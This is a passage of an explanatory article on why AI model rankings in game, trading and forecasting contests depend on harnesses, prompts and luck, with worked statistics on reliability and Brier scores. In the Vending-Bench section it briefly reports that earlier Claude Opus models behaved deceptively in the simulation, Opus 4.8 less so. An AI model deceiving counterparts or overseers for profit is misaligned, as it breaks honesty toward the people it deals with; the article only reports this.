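| GPT | Location, state of its team, money, tile colours | Button presses, a small map it built itself | Goal tracker and notepad |
| Gemini | Positions of objects, type of each tile, where it could walk | Pathfinding helper agent, running code, tools it wrote itself | Notepad, map markers and a "mental map" |

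These differences matter because neither Claude nor Gemini was good at reading the screen. Gemini got more detailed labels and a text version of a small map, so it had less to recognise for itself. It could also leave route-finding to a helper agent, usually a separate model call with its own instructions.

Zhang also changed Gemini's harness during the run. The stream's own page said this wasn't cheating because the project was "still actively being developed". That is a fair answer for an experiment, but no fixed system played the game from start to finish. Zhang could see where Gemini got stuck and adjust the software, and the finishing time doesn't account for that help.

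The published statistics are also hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish Pokémon Blue, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, and Claude took 35,000 actions to complete a small part of the game. Karten and colleagues found that the projects had no shared definition of "steps", "actions" or "turns". A walk to a door that takes 30 button presses would be 30 actions in a harness that counts presses, but one step in a harness that counts decisions and has a pathfinder to turn "go to the door" into those presses. Hours are not much easier to compare, because all three streams paused the game while the model was thinking.

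"Gemini finished and Claude did not" was therefore true of Gemini in Zhang's harness and Claude in Hershey's. It doesn't show how either model would have done in the other's harness. An anonymous researcher later ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Hershey's basic code. *Research Notes*, the resulting post, calls performance "highly dependent on the scaffold and tooling provided".

### Pokémon in a common harness

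The order of the models on the streams was probably still right. *Orak* (2025), a video game benchmark, ran many models on Pokémon Red in the same framework, three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 every time, DeepSeek R1 scored 75 every time, and Claude 3.7 averaged 63.9 with a standard deviation of 9.2. Three runs are few, but Gemini's lead over Claude was about twice that standard deviation. These scores don't translate into badges, so they can't show how much of Gemini's lead on the streams came from its harness.

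Karten and colleagues tested five newer models in one harness on Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, and GPT-5.2 was between those two models. An average human needed 1 hour 22 minutes. The game kept running while the model was thinking, so quick replies improved a model's time. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions, so ranking them by actions instead of time would have reversed their order.

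Without any harness, the leading models completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. With general-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code, they did better at first but lost track of their progress. In this game, a suitable harness mattered more than any difference between the leading models, since they all scored near zero without one.

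A good harness can also make up for an older model. Karten and colleagues ran a competition on the same route in the second half of 2025, and a team called Deepest finished in 2 hours 4 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 minutes faster than the newer Gemini 3 Flash averaged in the organisers' harness. Deepest gave its model a guidebook for each stage, pictures of the buildings it had to find and a pathfinding tool. Comparing one team's time with an average is rough, but the older model at least kept up.

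Sometimes it is unclear which model deserves the credit. The winner of that competition finished in 40 minutes by having a language model write scripts for each stage and then training a neural network to improve on them. In September 2026, a system called Jev completed Pokémon Red in under a week. According to *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026), Jev isn't a language model, and it picked its moves from a list of choices. Claude Opus 5 coached it through the dead ends, so Claude and whoever wrote the list both contributed to the result.

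A harness can't make every model play well, though. In Orak's tests, a small Llama model scored zero with each of four agent designs, including ones that made it plan and review its own play. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises Continual Harness, in which a model rewrites its own instructions, notes and helpers while it plays Pokémon. This closed most of the gap to a harness built by experts, but the weak model Flash-Lite stalled below 20%.

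The newest results in a common harness come from October 2026. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SpeedrunBench*, had four models play Pokémon Blue up to the first badge, using a general-purpose harness called OpenCode. They measured time in frames, the individual pictures that the game draws:

| Player | Frames to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 |
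| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 |
| Kimi K3 | did not get there |

A Claude model now leads, but the table includes no Gemini model and lists only one time per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run in the Karten test took more than three times as long as its fastest. If current models vary that much, the threefold gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 could be mostly luck.

### How Nof1 rewrote its prompt

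Nof1 avoided the main problem with the Pokémon streams by giving all six Alpha Arena models the same prompt and nearly the same harness. But its trial runs before the launch showed that the models were "highly sensitive to seemingly trivial prompt changes".

The early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the lists as oldest to newest, even though the prompt explained the order. A price that had risen from $100 to $110 would then seem to have fallen, so a model could reason soundly and still bet in the wrong direction. Nof1 fixed this by listing the oldest data first.

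The prompts had also used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same amount of money. Some models guessed this correctly, while others couldn't decide what to do. Defining the terms solved the problem. Nof1 called the ambiguity understandable but blamed the models for being so brittle, since a reliable agent should make a clear assumption and carry on. That is reasonable, but a contest with the original wording would partly have measured how well each model coped with a badly written prompt.

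Nof1 rewrote the prompt because of trading fees, to encourage fewer, larger trades. It also required each trade to have a target, a price at which to give up and a condition that would cancel the plan. It introduced leverage and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence.

These changes probably made all the models trade better, but they may not have helped them equally. In the trials, Qwen 3 routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and confidence seemed unrelated to results. An instruction to bet more when confident would therefore lead Qwen to make larger bets than GPT-5. Qwen did take the largest positions, and it won the season. It might have won under any prompt, but a prompt that fixed the size of every position could easily have produced a different ranking.

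The harness had similar effects. It showed each model its earlier exit plan but not its earlier decisions, and GPT-5 at one point failed to interpret its own phrase "EMA20 reclaim" (a reference to a moving average of the price). Nof1 accepts that more context might fix this. The settings also differed slightly, because Nof1 turned on the highest level of reasoning for every model except Qwen3-Max.

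### Why the same prompt can suit one model better

Giving every model the same prompt prevents an organiser from openly favouring one model, but the prompt can still suit some models better than others. Developers usually improve a prompt by watching a model fail and fixing what went wrong, so the revised prompt may work best for the model they happened to watch.

*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a case in which a harness tuned for one model lowered another model's score. A program repeatedly revised a plain harness to improve Claude Opus's performance on a set of workspace tasks. Gemini scored 73.89 in the plain harness and 68.41 in the revised one. A contest that gave both models the same Opus-tuned harness would therefore be unfair to Gemini.

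Extra help can also harm some models and be essential to others. Fujinuma and colleagues asked models to plan a fast route through one game level, either from scratch or by improving a slow route that already worked. Five of the six models tested both ways were about four to five times faster when they started from scratch, apparently because the slow route limited what they tried. The sixth, GLM 5.2, reached the goal only when it started from the slow route.

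*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* gives another example from programming. A harness that lets the model write its own tools during the task worked very well with Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 77.4% of the problems, but it cut the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's score by 68%.

Even models from one company respond differently to a change of prompt. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave four Claude models the same market data, with names and dates hidden, and asked them to build a program that predicts returns. They used ten prompts and kept the harness fixed, with five runs per model and prompt. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual rankings. These are the median scores for three of the prompts:

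| The prompt asks for | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, with a set way of checking the results | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.116 | 0.113 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM), tuned freely | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| Any single method | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.110 |

With the ridge regression prompt, the four models are practically tied and Sonnet is nominally first. With the decision-tree prompt, Sonnet comes last, at half the score of Opus. Part of the reason is probably how the models checked their work. Sonnet often tested its program on randomly chosen days, which have almost the same data as the neighboring days used for training, so a poor program looked excellent. The ridge regression prompt had told every model to leave a gap between training and test days. Adding a sentence with that instruction to the decision-tree prompt might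 have removed most of Sonnet's disadvantage.

These results are less certain than the table makes them look. Haiku had only three valid runs with the decision-tree prompt, and the difference between the models on that prompt is no longer statistically significant once one allows for the 27 tests in the study. Across the ten prompts, the choice of model explained between 18% and 71% of the variation in scores, and less than half of it on seven of them. (Most of the remainder was variation between runs with the same prompt.)

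### Legal moves in chess

The effect of a single change is easier to see in chess, because testers can run as many games as they like. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, in different versions of the harness. In the standard version, a model could retrieve the current board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. Each model played 30 games per version against an opponent that moved at random, and a draw counted as half a win.

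| Version | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% | 12 |
| No list of legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% | 50 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% | 25 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, moving the only action | 71.7% | 96.7% | 25 |
| Board in a compact text notation (FEN) | 63.3% | 95.0% | 32 |
| Previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% | 2 |

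o4-mini was ahead in every version, but its lead ranged from 2 points to 50. With 30 games, the standard error of each score is up to 9 points, so some of that range is luck. Grok's fall of 25 points without the list is about two standard errors, while o4-mini's rise of 13 points in the same version could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that Grok depended on the list far more than o4-mini did. An organiser who thought of the list as a minor convenience would have been deciding whether the contest was close or one-sided.

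Both models also did better when the prompt included the information they otherwise had to ask for. So the standard version partly tested how well a model handles a multi-step conversation with software, which matters for many jobs but is a different skill from playing chess.

The harness may also help explain why o3 received two very different ratings. Kolasani and colleagues estimated its rating at 758, while Kaggle estimated it at 1686. Taken at face value, that gap would mean the higher-rated version scores more than 99% of the points against the other. The two tests used different chess programs as opponents, and Kolasani and colleagues ran o3 at a low reasoning setting and without the record of earlier moves, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

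*ChessBench* (2026), a short paper signed "Claude.ai", reports a much larger effect from listing the legal moves, which raised the share of Claude Opus's moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. If that is right, providing a list would drastically change a contest. Kaggle's first chess event gave each model four attempts at a legal move. If attempts are independent, a model with an 8% success rate would get through a turn only 28% of the time and would forfeit almost immediately. At 73%, it would get through 99.5% of its turns and survive 30 of them about 85% of the time.

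But the paper leaves out which version of Opus took part, how many positions it faced and what the prompt said, so the result is weak evidence. The paper's explanation for the improvement, that the model no longer had to work out which moves are legal, also seems incomplete. A model that only has to copy a move from a list should get close to 100%, yet this one still failed 27% of the time. Perhaps it ignored the list or wrote moves in a form the software couldn't read. The direction of the effect fits the Grok result, but o4-mini's results are a good reason not to expect a similar jump from every model.

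*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a hobbyist's post, argues that language models play chess badly mostly because they are prompted poorly. It describes a harness that shows the board every turn, keeps each model's earlier reasoning and rejects illegal moves. The post has no measurements, and one of its observations is evidence against its argument. Even with the harness, the models described positions so wrongly that the hobbyist checked the logs to see whether they had received the board.

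Even professional testers have to fix their harnesses. In 2026, Epoch AI revised its chess-puzzle test so that the software prompts a model to continue if it stops before submitting a move, and tells it how much of its thinking budget is left. Failing to submit a correct move might matter to a user, but it doesn't show that the model can't solve the puzzle.

### Agent Market Arena

Researchers can test every model in every harness to find out which matters more. In 2025, Qian, Peng and colleagues did this for trading with Agent Market Arena, a live contest that combined four agent designs with five language models. According to Bencsik and colleagues' summary, the agent's design mattered more than the model inside it.

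The finding is plausible, since an agent's design determines what it reads and can affect how often it trades. But live trading involves so much luck that differences between designs deserve as much scepticism as differences between models. The finding gives us good reason not to credit the model for a trading result, but much less reason to think the winning design was better.

The harness can also affect what a result costs. Bencsik and colleagues cite a 2026 study of coding agents by Vats and Golev, who ran two models in three harnesses each. The choice of harness changed the amount of text processed by a factor of up to 40. Buyers pay for that text, so a model with low prices can still be expensive to use in a harness that processes much more of it.

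### One common harness, or the best one for each model?

Organisers can respond by putting every model in a common harness or by giving each model the harness that suits it best. A little notation helps to show what each choice measures. Write the average score of model *m* in harness *h* as

score(*m*, *h*) = overall average + *a*(*m*) + *b*(*h*) + *c*(*m*, *h*).

Here *a* is how good the model is across all the harnesses under consideration, *b* is how helpful the harness is across all the models, and *c* is how well that particular model and harness fit together. When Gemini plays in one harness and Claude in another, the difference between their scores mixes all three. With a common harness, *b* is the same for both models and cancels out, which leaves

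*a*(Gemini) − *a*(Claude) + *c*(Gemini, *h*) − *c*(Claude, *h*).

Giving two models the same harness doesn't isolate the models, because the harness can still suit one better than the other. In the chess study, o4-mini led by 12 points when both models used the standard harness and by 50 points when the list was removed for both. Averaging results over several common harnesses reduces the influence of any one harness.

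Testing models in a common harness shows what happens when one model replaces another and everything else stays the same. A company choosing a model for its existing software needs to know this, and should ideally run the test in that software. The result also applies when a developer releases a new version of a model and customers switch to it without changing anything else.

Giving each model its best harness instead tests what the model can achieve when set up well. This is the better test of capability, because failure in an unsuitable harness is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Models that made almost no progress in Pokémon Emerald without a harness reached the first badge with a good one. Comparing models in their best harnesses is also closer to the choice a buyer makes between finished products, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with its own software.

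It is hard to know when a harness is the best one. If one team spends six months on its harness and another spends a weekend, the contest mostly measures the teams. Automatic tuning might make the effort more equal. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models each improved their own harness by studying their failures, proposing small changes and keeping those that passed a test. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 132%, and also rose on tasks the models hadn't used for tuning. But this doesn't make the comparison equal either, because a model that is bad at improving harnesses will end up with a worse one.

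Luck tends to inflate the score of the best harness, just as it does the score of the top model in a table. In the chess study, o4-mini's best version scored 96.7% and Grok's best scored 75%, not counting a version in which the models played White. Even if all nine versions were equally good, the highest of nine scores from 30 games each would be up to about 13 points too high on average. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of games corrects for this, as it does for the top model.

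The two approaches suit different purposes, and Metaculus uses both, one in its model leaderboard and the other in its bot tournaments. An organiser with a small budget could learn a good deal by testing two models in each of two harnesses, with several runs of each combination. If the same model wins in both harnesses, the organiser has some reason to credit the model, but if the order reverses, an accurate headline has to name the harness as well as the model.

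## Do rankings hold when a contest is repeated or checked against other tests?

Repeating a contest shows how much of its ranking was luck. The more closely the rankings from different runs agree, the more *reliable* the contest is. Alpha Arena and most other public contests run each model only once, so their results can't show how reliable they are. Several research groups have repeated similar tasks often enough to measure reliability.

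### What reliability measures

Scores differ partly because some models are better than others, and partly because the same model does better in some runs than in others. If the prompt and harness stay fixed, the score of model *m* in run *r* is

score(*m*, *r*) = overall average + *a*(*m*) + *e*(*m*, *r*),

where *a* is the model's lasting advantage in that set-up and *e* is the luck of the run. Let *B* be the variance of *a* (the differences between models) and *W* the variance of *e* (the differences between runs of one model). The reliability of a single run is then

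*B* / (*B* + *W*).

A reliability of 0 means luck alone decides the order, and a reliability of 1 means every repeat would give the same scores. In between, the reliability is also the expected correlation between the scores from two separate repeats. Averaging *k* runs of each model divides *W* by *k*, so the reliability rises to *B* / (*B* + *W*/*k*).

### Business Arena

The best data come from a simulated shop. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, gave each of 15 models $80,000 to run an export business, with products and supplier offers taken from real listings on Alibaba.com. The model chooses what to stock and where to sell it, sets prices, advertises, answers buyers and applies for permits. Its score is its final worth, which counts cash and unsold stock (at a discount) minus debts. Every model had ten runs. These are ten of the 15:

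| Model | Average final worth | Standard deviation | Runs without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | $28,321 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | $31,759 | 6 |
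| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $46,130 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 0 |

Across all 15 models, 51% of runs lost money. The researchers also wrote baseline trading programs that used only information the models could see. The best of these made $436,195, more than twice the winner's average.

The differences between models were large compared with the chance variation between runs. The published figures imply that the models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of about $50,000, while a single model's runs typically land about $39,000 from its own average. The squares of these two numbers are *B* and *W*, which give a reliability of 0.626 for a single run and 0.944 for ten runs per model.

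Pan and colleagues also checked the ranking directly by randomly splitting each model's ten runs into two sets of five and ranking the models on each set. They repeated this 50,000 times. The two rankings agreed very well by the standards of public contests, with an average correlation of 0.898, and the same three models led both in 98.7% of the splits.

The winner is much less certain. If final worth is roughly normally distributed, the averages and spreads in the table imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro would lead a fresh set of five runs about 63% of the time. Two sets of five would have the same leader only about half the time. With one run per model, as in Alpha Arena, Gemini would win slightly less than half of the contests.

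### Why the extremes are stable and close rivals are not

With one run each, Gemini 3.1 Pro would finish ahead of MiniMax M2.5 about 99% of the time, because the gap between their averages is more than twice the typical chance variation in the difference between single runs. It would finish ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol only about 60% of the time, and it would take about 140 runs of each model to have the usual 80% chance of confirming that smaller lead. The same three models keep finishing on top because third place is $38,000 ahead of fourth, but that gap doesn't help to rank the three against each other.

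Reliability therefore depends on which models enter the contest as well as on the contest itself. For the top three alone, the same calculation gives their ten-run averages an estimated reliability of zero, because the gaps between them are no larger than luck would usually produce. The three may still differ in ability, but the contest provides almost no evidence about which is best, even though it ranks all 15 models very well. An organiser can also raise the reported reliability by adding a few very weak models, without measuring the strong ones any better.

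In the market-prediction study by Bencsik and colleagues, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation on seven of the ten prompts, compared with 64.8% in Business Arena. But Business Arena compared models from many companies, including some that nearly always lost money, while the market-prediction study compared four Claude models. The prompt with the strictest instructions left those models especially little room to differ. On that prompt, the choice of model explained 18% of the variation, hardly more than the 16% or so that luck alone would produce with four models and five runs each.

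Five runs per model were also too few. The researchers calculated that it takes 17 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one standard deviation between two models, or 27 to compare all four with each other. With five runs, a test would detect a gap that large only about 30% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" in this study is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good.

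### Repeating the run but not the market

All of Business Arena's runs took place in the same simulated market. Pan and colleagues say that their reliability figures apply only to that market, and that testing whether the ranking holds in others would require several markets. A model whose behavior happened to suit that market would do well in all ten runs, and the calculation would count this as lasting skill.

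Bencsik and colleagues found that results from a single market can be badly misleading. They work for Everesteer, a company that runs financial prediction contests, and they tested agents on its platform. The agents could first check their prediction programs on a practice year, then bet play money on them in four later rounds of about a year each. Across 361 programs, the practice score and the average score in the later rounds had a correlation of −0.62. A contest held in the practice year alone would have largely reversed the programs' later ranking, and repeating it on the same year would have produced the same misleading order more precisely.

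Some agents relied so heavily on the practice year that they reversed their predictions before betting. They lost 24 of those 25 bets, while only 16 of the 714 other bets lost.

Repeated runs in one market also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Eight Opus 5.5 agents, given the same prompt and free to choose their methods, had such similar daily results that Bencsik and colleagues estimate they provided as much information as about 1.2 independent agents. Running more copies would have measured the model's performance in those years more precisely, but would have shown very little about its performance in other years.

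### The same prices, different trades

A model can also behave very differently from one run to the next when the market data stay the same. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) gave six models the daily bitcoin prices of 2025 and asked them each day whether to buy, hold or sell. The researchers repeated this five times with *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, at zero. At that setting a model should in theory always pick the most likely word and repeat itself exactly, but tiny rounding differences in the computation can change a word, and one different decision can alter what follows.

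Grok 4.1 Fast's Sharpe ratio over the year ranged from −2.11 to −0.70 in these five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 10% in its best run and lost about 30% in its worst. Any two runs of Gemini 3 Pro chose the same action on only 36% to 48% of days, not much more than the 33% expected from random choices. GPT-5.2 was far more consistent, at 88%, partly because it chose to hold on more than 80% of days. All the runs faced the same prices, so this variation adds to the market luck that already makes a one-year Sharpe ratio so uncertain.

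The researchers conclude that live trading contests are a poor way to compare models, and propose having the models write trading programs instead. A program always makes the same trades on the same prices, so the only randomness comes from how the model writes it. They tested 35,190 programs on five years of prices for two cryptocurrencies and five American stocks. Repeated attempts at the same task gave similar results. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average return and Sharpe ratio, both on strategies collected from real sources and on tasks written for the study.

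Zhang and colleagues take this stable order as evidence of real differences in ability, but their numbers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that some programs spent more time in the market. The programs could only buy an asset or hold cash, and the assets mostly rose over the five years. Suppose a program owns the asset for a fraction *f* of the days, chosen without skill. Its average return is proportional to *f* and its volatility to √*f*, so its Sharpe ratio is proportional to √*f*. Spending more time in the market therefore raises the Sharpe ratio and the volatility by the same factor.

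On the tasks written for the study, the models' average Sharpe ratios were nearly proportional to their average volatility. Gemini 3 Pro's programs had a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 and a volatility of 26%, while GPT-5.2's had 0.42 and 16%. For all six models, the Sharpe ratio divided by the volatility was between 2.40 and 2.56. The comparison is rough because these are averages over many tasks and assets, but the programs may well have differed mainly in how long they stayed invested. If so, the ranking is a reliable measure of the models' appetite for risk but weak evidence of which model is better at designing strategies.

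### When similar contests disagree

Vending-Bench 2, a vending-machine simulation, is similar to Business Arena but smaller. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500. In Business Arena, by contrast, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with twice as much as Opus 4.6.

The different Gemini versions could explain this, as could the different tasks, since running a vending machine involves no tariffs or export permits. Luck could also have a large effect over only five runs. In Business Arena, the standard deviation for both Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 35% of the average. If balances in Vending-Bench 2 vary as much, the $2,500 gap is only about 1.6 standard errors.

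Claude Opus 5 holds the record in the head-to-head version, Vending-Bench Arena, with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). But the record means less because scores depend on the opponents. A shop earns more beside rivals that keep their prices high than beside one that undercuts everybody, so averages from different line-ups aren't comparable. A win over a particular rival is easier to interpret. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported one such win in April, based on a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

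Agreement between the two formats is more convincing than either result alone. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 performed worse in both. Andon Labs also found Opus 4.8 less deceptive than its predecessors, so the drop may reflect a change in behavior more than a loss of ability. In Business Arena, however, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 finished $880 apart, with a standard error of about $15,000, so the gap is too small to rank them.

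There was another reversal on Everesteer's platform, where Kimi K3 agents earned 11.1% on their play money and GPT-5.6 Sol agents earned 2.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol had comfortably beaten Kimi K3 in Business Arena. Half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never placed a bet. In one of the experiments, they ended their turn while still building their programs, and nothing in the harness restarted them. That matters a lot to anyone who wants to use the model in that harness, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at prediction.

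Even within one contest, the ranking depends on the measure. In Business Arena, Opus 4.8 sold to 84% of the buyers who inquired, the highest share of any model, but came seventh. The winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sold to 57%.

### Do good general models trade well?

We might expect a contest that measures something useful to agree, at least loosely, with other tests of ability. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) looked for such agreement in trading by running 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided one simulated portfolio between 15 American stocks and cash, and another between bets on ten yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would agree a ceasefire in 2025.

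The researchers then compared the returns with the models' scores in LMArena's crowd votes. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. The models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost unrelated to each other. GPT-4.1 had the best return in stocks, 6.25%, but lost 34% on Polymarket.

Yu and colleagues conclude that strong general ability doesn't carry over to trading. They may be right, since there is no obvious reason why a model that writes pleasing answers would also judge risk well. But as with the Hong Kong currency contest, luck in the returns could also explain the mismatch.

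Reliability determines how much luck can hide. Luck in one test is unrelated to luck in the other, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance between them, the part of a correlation that measures whether the scores rise and fall together. But it does make each set of scores more spread out. A test's observed standard deviation is the true one divided by the square root of its reliability, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

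observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

This gives the correlation one should expect to observe when the true relation is perfect:

| Reliability of the contest | Reliability of the other test | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

Two highly reliable tests that disagree must be measuring different things, but if the results of one depend mostly on luck, the correlation would be low whether or not they measure the same thing.

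### How much of those fifty days was luck?

The stock results were probably mostly luck. In Wang's simulations, where most runs lasted about a year, two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Gaps due to luck grow with the square root of time, so they should average about 2.3 points over 50 days. Pairs of different models among the 21 in LiveTradeBench finished only 1.5 points apart on average. The comparison is rough because the stocks and harnesses differed, but it suggests that any lasting differences between the models were small.

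Alpha Arena's first season, which began shortly before LiveTradeBench ended, doesn't support the stock ranking either. GPT-5 came third of 21 in LiveTradeBench's stock portfolio but last of six in Alpha Arena, while DeepSeek V3.1 came 16th in LiveTradeBench and second in Alpha Arena. Trading stocks may require different habits from trading leveraged cryptocurrency, as the models did in Alpha Arena, but luck would produce the same kind of disagreement.

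With only 21 models, the observed correlation of 0.054 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about −0.39 to 0.47. If the reliability of the stock returns was 0.1, even a perfect relation with LMArena scores would produce an observed correlation of about 0.30, well inside that interval. The result rules out a perfect relation only if the returns' reliability was above roughly 0.25. The stock results are therefore compatible both with trading being a separate skill and with it being closely related to general ability.

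Noise explains the Polymarket result less well. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, but it doesn't normally turn a strong positive one into −0.38. The interval for that result runs from −0.70 to 0.06, which would be evidence against a strong positive relation if the 21 models had bet independently. However, they chose from the same ten questions and often reacted to the same news in the same way. On 13 October, for example, most of them switched from betting against a ceasefire in Ukraine to betting on one, and didn't profit. Two or three such mistakes shared by the higher-rated models could account for the whole correlation.

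Yu and colleagues tested whether the models were just guessing. They recalculated each model's return as if it had always held the portfolio it had chosen some days earlier. On Polymarket, returns fell by about two percentage points as the delay grew, so the models' decisions probably contained some useful information. In stocks, a two-day delay improved returns very slightly. But the test measures whether the models' timing helped on average, while a ranking depends entirely on differences between models. All 21 could have reacted sensibly to the news without any of them being better at it than the others.

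A better check would be to compare the rankings from the first 25 days and the last 25. Running several copies of each model over the same days would also help distinguish a model's randomness from its consistent behavior, although all the copies would be subject to the same market luck. If the ranking held across several different periods and still had no relation to the models' general scores, that would be much better evidence that trading is a separate skill.

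## Are prediction leagues better evidence?

Prediction leagues avoid several problems of the trading contests. They can include hundreds of questions on mostly unrelated subjects within a few months, while accounts that trade cryptocurrency all depend on the same few prices. A forecaster can't get ahead by borrowing money, and look-ahead bias isn't a problem when the event hasn't happened yet.

In Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, a new question opened every two hours and stayed open for 90 minutes. One asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots submitted their forecasts automatically, and Metaculus eventually scored 297 questions.

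### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the *Brier score*. It is the average squared difference, over all the questions, between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that three unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening. A careful forecaster gives each one 80%, and an overconfident forecaster gives each one 100%. If two of the events happen, the careful forecaster scores (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.8²)/3 = 0.24, and the overconfident one scores (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33. These are all the possible results:

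| Events that happen | Probability | Careful forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 38.4% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The overconfident forecaster wins this short league slightly more than half the time, despite a worse expected score (0.20 against 0.16). The forecaster would win a league of 30 such questions about 4% of the time, and a league of 100 only 0.2% of the time.

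In the long run the Brier score rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating always makes the expected score worse. Exaggerating can still help in a league that rewards only first place, because it makes an extreme score more likely.

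Profit doesn't reward honesty in this way, even on prediction markets, where people bet on the same kinds of events. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a test in which six models traded on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on average on Polymarket. A gap that large probably reflects trading conditions more than how well the models predict events. Speed also helps traders make money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a startup founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and points out that an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. It could profit that way without forecasting better than people who have time to check only a few.

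### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus makes the most direct comparison between bots and human experts. Ten professional forecasters, picked for their record on the site, answer some of the tournament's questions. Metaculus combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median, and does the same for a team of ten bots. It chooses the bots by their results on the questions the professionals don't answer, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate the team's score.

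The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. If the bots gave 75% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score −6.5. Zero means the teams did equally well. The latest results, in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are almost level:

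| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. This means that two equal teams would finish at least this far apart 93.5% of the time, not that there is a 93.5% chance the teams are equal. The summer score is closer than the spring score, but it isn't stronger evidence of a tie because its interval is wider. Either team could really be ahead by six points, roughly the difference between 75% and 80% in the example.

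The two teams had 99 questions in common in the spring. The professionals did better on 64% of them, a split that evenly matched teams would produce only about 1% of the time. They did not clearly win on points, though, because the bots tended to win by larger margins and nearly caught up.

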